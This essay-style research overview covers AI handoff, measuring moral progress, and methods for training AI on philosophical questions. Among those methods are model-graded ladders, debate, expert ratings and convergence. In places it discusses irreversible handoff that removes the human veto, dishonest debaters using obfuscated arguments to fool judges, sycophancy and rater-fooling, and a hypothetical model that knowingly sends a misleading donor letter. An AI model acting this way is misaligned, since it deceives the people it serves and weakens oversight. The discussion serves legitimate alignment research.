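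In an essay, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog recommends a legal process through which humans could take back control from AI systems, at least if handoff happens early. The blogger also argues that leaving humans in charge is not clearly safer, since people have kept harmful institutions going for centuries. But humans who keep power can still hand it over later, while humans who have given it up can recover it only if far more intelligent systems cooperate or remain controllable. In a Forethought podcast, the blogger and Fin Moorhouse discussed making handoff irreversible instead. This would prevent people from taking back control after the AI systems made a correct but unpopular decision, but also after they made a terrible mistake.

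The essay compares a human veto over superior AI systems to letting a novice overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. In chess, however, a bad move can cost at most one game. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions. Of these, 990 bring a benefit of 1 each, and ten are disasters that cost 500 each. Human overseers block a fifth of the good decisions and half of the disasters. The totals are

without a veto: 990 − 10 × 500 = −4,010

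with a veto: 792 − 5 × 500 = −1,708.

The veto is worth having even though 198 of its 203 uses are mistakes. But if each disaster lowers the total by only 10, the total is 890 without the veto and 742 with it, so the novice should not use it. The case for a veto therefore depends on how bad the AI system's worst errors would be and whether people could spot them. It also assumes that waiting is safe, which may be false in an emergency.

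A limited form of handoff could also fail because people abandon it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people can adopt an AI system that prevents them from acting selfishly. This makes their promises credible, so people who cooperate only when they expect others to do so start cooperating. Selfish people gain even more from this, so their share of the population grows, and demand for the AI system eventually falls to zero. Cooperation can survive, but isn't guaranteed to, if people can refuse to deal with one another. The model describes voluntary adoption, so it doesn't apply to AI systems that govern everyone.

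### What to measure, and how it could mislead

Researchers could measure a society's consistency by giving people pairs of cases that differ only in the victim's nationality or sex, or by comparing how laws treat such cases. AI could do this on a large scale. But a reform can be good and still reduce consistency. In 1918 Britain gave the parliamentary vote to nearly all men over 21, but only to women over 30 who met a property qualification. This drew an arbitrary line among women, all of whom had previously been excluded, but it was clearly an improvement for the millions who could now vote.

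The treatment of excluded groups is a better measure of conduct. Researchers would list the groups with the fewest rights and track their legal protection, income, imprisonment and early deaths. These figures can mislead if they cover only the people who remain in a country, because expelling the poorest minority would improve the averages. Researchers should therefore follow the same people wherever they go. The list also depends on moral judgements. If it left out pigs, researchers would see no change when a country abolished factory farming. Including chatbots might lead them to record progress when a law protected software that feels nothing.

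Surveys can also ask whether people still endorse a change after reflecting on it. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) comes close to testing this for AI's influence. It compares that influence with the effect of deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings, discuss an issue in small groups and question experts. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models for about ten minutes. Most discussed proposals from earlier polls, and across 65 proposals their average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in those polls. People who chatted about travel instead showed no such pattern.

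But the conversations with models did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which the polls had narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be one reason. They also warn against training models to match the polls, since a model might sometimes give people better information than a poll did.

People can sincerely endorse a bad arrangement even after reflection, because they reflect with the values they grew up with. In 1908 British women founded a national league to oppose votes for women, and many of its members had thought hard about the question. Researchers should therefore check whether people still endorse an arrangement after living under a different one.

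Later generations can judge a moral change knowing how it turned out, but they also grew up with it. If chatbots persuaded everyone that factory farming was harmless, the next generation would probably approve of it, and a survey would count the change as progress. This measure would therefore miss the lock-in of bad values that some people fear. Later generations' approval is more convincing when they have heard the case against the change and could still reverse it.

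Because these measures fail in different circumstances, researchers should use several of them and decide in advance what would count as a setback. To find out whether AI speeds up moral progress, they would also need a comparison. For example, 60 towns could hold assemblies on housing for disabled residents, all with the same budget, experts and questions. Researchers would randomly assign AI mediators to 30 towns and human mediators to the rest. Five years later, they would compare how soon each town had acted, how residents' lives had changed, and whether participants still agreed with their decisions.

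## How could AI be trained and checked on questions that have no agreed answer?

Comparing towns over five years could show whether AI helps a society, but it is too slow for training a model, which requires a score for each of the thousands of answers the model tries. In mathematics, a proof checker supplies the score. For conceptual questions, where nobody can say which conclusion is right, developers need another way to reward good reasoning. A competition for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy drew 90 entries, and AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* includes the judges' praise and criticisms.

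### Models that grade their successors

Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder":

1. Philosophers design tests and grade models on philosophical skill.
2. Developers use the grades to improve the models until they are somewhat better than most philosophers.
3. Those models grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

The graders mark the reasoning, not the conclusion, so a utilitarian grader should give a high grade to a well-argued defence of Kant. Graders may still count a wild conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, as a sign that the reasoning went wrong.

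The ladder depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Many readers of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit can tell that his work is very good, although they could not have written it. A reader on Forethought's site objected that the general claim is not at all obvious. Parfit is also a doubtful example because his readers know his reputation. Philosophers could test the claim without AI by giving students anonymous papers by average and outstanding philosophers and checking whether the students rank them as specialists do.

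Graders could also become worse at recognising better work as the work improves. Suppose developers make many versions of each generation and keep the one the graders like best. The first round raises quality by 2 standard deviations. If the correlation between the graders' scores and real quality stayed the same, each later generation would add another 2. But if the correlation halves with each generation, the gains are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their total never exceeds 4.

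Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be surprising if the ability to recognise better philosophy stopped abruptly at some level. A gradual decline would still be enough to end the improvement, though perhaps at a useful level. In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Leong makes this point about a similar process he calls a "wisdom explosion", which doesn't have to continue forever as long as it levels off above the human level.

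A worse outcome is that the graders start rewarding the wrong thing. AI judges have already reversed experts' rankings of literature reviews, and Qwen overrated bad critiques more often when a model had written them. If graders reward fluency instead of depth, the next generation of models will be more fluent without being deeper, and those models will then do the grading. Philosophers could guard against this by regrading a sample from every generation, but only while they can follow the arguments.

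The ladder might also lead to more than one moral theory. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, but hopes that enough skill would reveal which moral theory is true, just as enough skill in biology reveals that evolution is true. But biologists had fossils and inherited traits, which would have counted against evolution if it were false, and it is unclear what would count against a false moral theory in the same way.

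### Choosing rules of reasoning where the answers are known

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, would start from questions that do have answers. He explained his plan in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice:

1. Write several sets of rules for good reasoning in ordinary language.
2. Train AI systems to follow them, with another model checking whether they do.
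3. Find out which rules lead to the most accurate answers on verifiable questions.
4. Apply the best rules to questions that nobody can check.

One rule might be to ask whether an argument would still seem convincing if it favoured the other political side. Shulman wants as few rules as possible, because a long enough list could contain the answers. He would also train a system to deceive people while obeying the rules, since its success would show that the rules are too weak.

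He gives a good example of what a single rule can achieve. Some journals now accept or reject a study before anyone knows its results, based on a plan that the researchers have to follow. By his account, these studies hold up about as well as they should when others repeat them, while only around half of the ordinary studies in prestigious journals do. The journals became more reliable without anyone knowing in advance which hypotheses were true.

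In Bentham's Bulldog's version, the systems differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, whether they prefer simple theories or a close fit with the data, and whether they trust judgements about particular cases over general principles. The essay calls this arguably the most promising plan for AI philosophy. The plan depends on the assumption that whatever works on verifiable questions also works on unverifiable ones.

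Skill at mathematics and logic may not carry over to philosophy. Reasoning mode has made models much better at mathematics and programming, but it made little difference to how well they judged philosophical arguments. In the essay *Should we just be building more datasets?*, Gabriel Recchia warns that a model might become very good at finding errors in mathematics and logic without becoming good at finding them in philosophy or economics.

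Even perfect results on verifiable questions might leave the rules that matter for ethics untested. Two systems could treat evidence in exactly the same way but differ when a moral principle conflicts with a judgement about a case, with one keeping the principle and the other keeping the judgement. The first might accept that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a billion excellent lives, while the second rejects this. They would still make identical forecasts of elections and experiments, so their forecasts couldn't show which of them is better at ethics.

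Shulman could reply that scientists face a similar choice when an elegant theory conflicts with a measurement, and that we can count how often it was right to trust the theory and how often the measurement. Such a count would help only if moral intuitions were about as reliable as measurements, which philosophers disagree about.

One of Forethought's readers suggested thinking about how verifiable and unverifiable questions differ and adjusting for the difference. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the systems should also have to give the right answers to unverifiable questions that people are already confident about. The reader objected that someone has to decide which answers count as right, and that doing this well requires the method the plan is supposed to find. The reader would also ask whether the systems' rules seem plausible in themselves.

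The plan looks most useful for the factual claims inside moral disputes. Shulman recalls that people who wanted to keep women out of a profession used to argue that women did not want to enter it, but if that were true, there would have been no need to keep them out. A system that was reliable about facts and logic would expose the flaw in arguments like this one, whatever position it took on the foundations of ethics.

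Researchers could measure how well the rules carry over between fields before relying on them. They might rank 20 sets of rules by accuracy in physics, then again in history, economics and law. If the ranking in physics did little to predict the ranking in history, it would be rash to expect it to predict much about ethics.

Shulman also suggests harder tests, such as whether a system with only the data available in 1900 could forecast quantum mechanics. But history offers few such tests, and they are not independent. A system trained on the right answer about quantum mechanics would have a head start on a question about nuclear weapons.

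### Debate, and arguments too tangled to judge

In an AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Developers can then train the models by rewarding the winner. They hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, and that the debaters will narrow their disagreement to a point small enough for the judge to check.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states the usual assumption in this research, that the true answers come from a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI system. In theory, if the number of debate rounds can then grow polynomially with the length of the question (as its square or cube, for example), a judge can certify the answer to any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. But for a question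 such as whether the teletransported traveller survives, people disagree about whether such a function exists, and if it does, nobody knows whether an AI system can compute it easily.

Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with known answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three earlier studies in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single model that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When people questioned a single model, they made many of their mistakes because the model hid the relevant evidence. Someone who asks one chatbot about free will is in much the same position, except that they don't know whether the chatbot is arguing for the right answer.

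More recent results are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the evidence for that change is weaker (p = 0.068, against 0.044 for GPT-5.2). Human judges also benefited, especially those who were less confident in their initial opinion. Debate may therefore help philosophers less, since they often have firm opinions about the questions they work on.

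The main theoretical difficulty is the "obfuscated argument". Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument of 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false, perhaps because it has solved the problem another way, but can't find the bad step. If it challenges a step at random, it has a 1% chance of picking the bad one. Otherwise, the judge finds nothing wrong with the challenged step and gives the win to the dishonest debater. Training on such verdicts would teach models to write arguments whose errors are hard to find.

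*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents rules for debate that provably deal with this difficulty, but only for "sufficiently stable" problems, which are roughly those where small errors about individual steps can't overturn the answer. Many philosophical arguments are not like this, because they are long chains in which a slight doubt about every step leaves the conclusion very doubtful. The rules are more likely to work for an argument that rests on many separate considerations, any of which could be dropped without much loss.

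Cooper and colleagues think obfuscated arguments are at least as serious a problem in philosophy as elsewhere, but they still see their dataset of rated critiques mainly as a step towards AI debates on conceptual questions. A judge must be able to tell good objections from bad ones. They see no clear alternative to such methods in philosophy, apart from not using AI at all.

In a debate about whether a person survives teletransportation, one debater might point out that the machine could make two copies of the traveller. The other might reply that the traveller survives only if there is a single copy. The first could then ask how a person's survival could depend on whether a machine somewhere else has built another body. By this point the judge would understand the issue much better than at the start. But some judges would find this dependence absurd and others would accept it, and another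 round of argument might not change that.

Such a debate might therefore help people find the premise on which they differ, but be a poor way to find out who is right about it. If developers reward the winner anyway, the models will learn which intuitions their judges have. A judge could instead reward debaters for clarifying the disagreement, whichever side they took. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) leaves "fuzzy" tasks, which have no automatic check, to future work, but notes that better supervision would be most valuable there.

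### Training on experts' ratings

Developers could also collect experts' ratings of arguments, train one model to predict those ratings, and reward a second model when its arguments get high predicted ratings. Recchia's essay proposes building many datasets for this purpose, covering both plain errors and arguments that mislead without saying anything false, for example by leaving out facts that support the other side.

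Recchia is particularly interested in the skill of recognising that there is an error without knowing where it is. Someone who solves an equation can check the answer by putting it back into the equation, and if the two sides don't match, there must be a mistake. Philosophers do something similar when they reject a long argument because it implies that nobody has ever had a reason to do anything. A model with this skill would be a better judge of obfuscated arguments. The check is less decisive in philosophy, though, because a conclusion that looks absurd is occasionally right.

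*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents datasets of this kind for medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language with a strictly logical grammar, but not for philosophy. The researchers test separately whether a model can tell that a solution is flawed and whether it identifies the same flaw as the expert. Part of the programming test uses arguments with the right verdict on a program but the wrong account of what is wrong with it.

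The same distinction matters in philosophy. A judge could correctly decide that the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs fails, but give the bad reason that its first premise contains an "ought". A test that recorded only verdicts would count this as a success, and training on that test would reinforce the bad reason.

Linh Chi Nguyen, one of the competition's judges, liked the simplicity of Recchia's proposal but found it unoriginal. She thought its success would depend on exactly what went into the data, which Recchia had described in too little detail, and that he had not examined whether more data would help with wisdom at all. AI Impacts notes that Recchia later added more detail. Another judge, the philosopher Bradford Saad, pointed out that philosophers could already help build such datasets.

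A model that learns from ratings may learn to write arguments that merely look good to the rater. Suppose it writes 1,000 arguments, of which ten are excellent. The rater gives top marks to all ten and mistakenly to 2% of the other 990, or about 20. Two thirds of the rewards then go to bad arguments, despite the rater's low error rate. As training continues, the model will produce more arguments with whatever features fooled the rater.

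Leong thinks this danger is especially great when the goal is wisdom. People disagree about what is wise, and it may take many years and many situations to tell whether advice was good. People also tend to reveal what they already think when they ask about such matters, which makes it easier for a model to flatter them. Combining many raters' opinions can also make advice worse. The investor Warren Buffett may give wise advice about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual life, but a mixture of the two might be foolish. In ethics, a model that learned from both Kantians and utilitarians could end up with a combination of principles that neither group would defend.

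Leong prefers to train a separate model to imitate each of several wise people and let users consult all the models. Developers can check imitation much more easily than wisdom. They can ask the person "Would you say this?", or hold back some of a dead author's writings and see whether the model predicts them. The model trained on Dennett's works suggests that fairly good imitation was possible even with the systems of 2020. But a perfect imitation of a philosopher would repeat the philosopher's mistakes, and someone still has to choose whom to imitate. Nguyen found Leong's comparison of approaches more valuable than his case for this one.

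### What people would endorse on reflection

All these methods need a target. In January 2026, Carlsmith suggested "human-like philosophy", meaning the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He thinks of philosophy partly as extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, people understand honesty well enough in conversations with friends, but an AI system that can predict how millions of people will react to each wording has to decide what honesty requires in a situation no human has been in.

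This goal makes sense even if no way of extending the concept is objectively right. But people might endorse different extensions after reflection, and developers would then have to decide whose reflection counts.

An answer key for human-like philosophy would have to record what people conclude after they have had time to think, heard the objections and considered how their conclusion fits with their other judgments. If they ended up in two camps, the key should include both positions, because an average of the two might satisfy neither camp. People would also have to reflect without help from the model being tested, because a persuasive model could influence the answers it is checked against. Conversations with chatbots have moved people towards either of two rival moral theories.

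Carlsmith's main worry is that advanced systems may be able to do this kind of philosophy without being disposed to do it, so a test must check their disposition as well as their ability.

Suppose a charity asks a model to write to its donors. The sentence "We reached 10,000 children last year" is true, but 9,900 of those children only received a leaflet. In a philosophy exam, the model correctly explains why the sentence is misleading, but it still uses the sentence in the letter because it would please the charity. The exam measures only the model's ability, so to measure its disposition, testers would have to put the problem into an ordinary task without pointing it out and see what the model does. They should also vary what the user hopes to hear, since a sycophantic model may reason well only when good reasoning is welcome.

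For training, Carlsmith recommends collecting examples of people doing philosophy while making real decisions, more than the theoretical arguments that fill academic papers. He also wants researchers to study, under secure conditions, what happens when models reflect on their own principles and perhaps even modify themselves. Tools for examining a model's internal workings could help show whether its written reasoning is what produced its decision.

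A model does not have to match human thinking exactly. Two honest people can have slightly different ideas of honesty and still act honestly whenever it matters, and Carlsmith thinks an AI system with a somewhat inhuman idea of honesty could do the same. He would leave many of the most delicate questions until safe AI systems can help people work on them. Questions about manipulation are harder to postpone, because the systems that help with this research may already be able to manipulate the researchers.

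### When is agreement between models evidence?

Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different models and trusting them on the subjects where they converge. Shulman makes a similar suggestion for factual questions. Scientists of every religion agree about when the dinosaurs lived, although their religions have different creation stories. If people from rival parties and countries each trained an AI system for accuracy and got the same answer, an outsider would have good reason to believe it.

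How good a reason it is depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose five models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If all five models make the same errors, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as one model alone.

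| Errors of the five models | Majority is right | All five agree | Right when all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 68% | 9% | 88% |
| Shared on half the questions, independent on the rest | 64% | 54% | 62% |
| All shared | 60% | 100% | 60% |

In the last column, a unanimous verdict from independent models is right 88% of the time. If the models behave like a single model on just half of the questions, this falls to 62%, because most of the unanimous verdicts come from that half. The majority in a split vote would be right slightly more often, 66% of the time, because the models cannot all have made the same mistake.

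Taking the majority answer of independent models helps only if each model is more likely to be right than wrong. With 101 such models, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each model is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Researchers can find out which of these situations they are in when a question is verifiable, but nobody knows when the question is conceptual.

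Current models probably share many mistakes because their training is similar. Training alone can also change a model's philosophical opinions, as Kimi's shift towards causal decision theory showed. Agreement between models would be more convincing if they had learned from different texts and reached the same conclusion by different arguments. Bentham's Bulldog also hopes to compare methods, so that a result from the ladder could support one from Shulman's plan, but the support would be weak if both methods had started from the same model.

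Researchers can estimate how many errors models share by testing them on questions with known answers. If two models are each wrong on 40% of the questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 16%. If both are wrong on 35%, they share nearly all their errors. Researchers could also test the models on philosophical arguments in which experts have found a definite flaw, and count how often the models miss the same flaw. A high rate of shared errors would be a reason to distrust agreement between the models. A low rate would be weaker evidence that their agreement is reliable, because they might share more errors on conceptual questions than on the test questions.

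There also has to be something for the models to converge on. Thane Ruthenis offers a reason to think that there is. Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, argues that the core of philosophical reasoning is finding new concepts that divide a subject into parts that people can study separately. Take a large number of trees, and let Lᵢ stand for all the details of one of them. A good general concept of a tree, H, captures what the trees have in common, so that anyone who has it learns almost nothing more about one tree by examining the others:

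P(Lᵢ | H and all the other trees) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H).

Whether a concept passes this test depends on the trees, not on who studies them. Ruthenis therefore expects any efficient reasoner to arrive at roughly the same concepts. He takes persistent disagreement, such as between schools of psychology, as a sign that nobody has found the right ones yet. He hopes a definition like this will eventually let people divide up philosophical projects and measure whether they succeed. He was very sceptical that language models could do this work, because he thought they could apply the concepts they had learned but not derive new ones.

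David Manley, a philosopher who judged the competition, thought the definition captured only one characteristic thing philosophers do. It is least helpful in ethics, as Ruthenis partly recognises. Someone has to decide which moral judgements to include before looking for what they have in common, and Ruthenis accepts that this choice is itself a value judgement. If one developer leaves out the judgements of violent criminals and another includes them, their systems could arrive at different principles without either making a mistake.

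For someone who accepts Carlsmith's goal, the models' shared dependence on human writing is partly useful, because they can hardly learn how humans extend their concepts without it. But five models trained on the same books could still all extend the concept of honesty in the same non-human way, so the people who use that concept would have to check the result.
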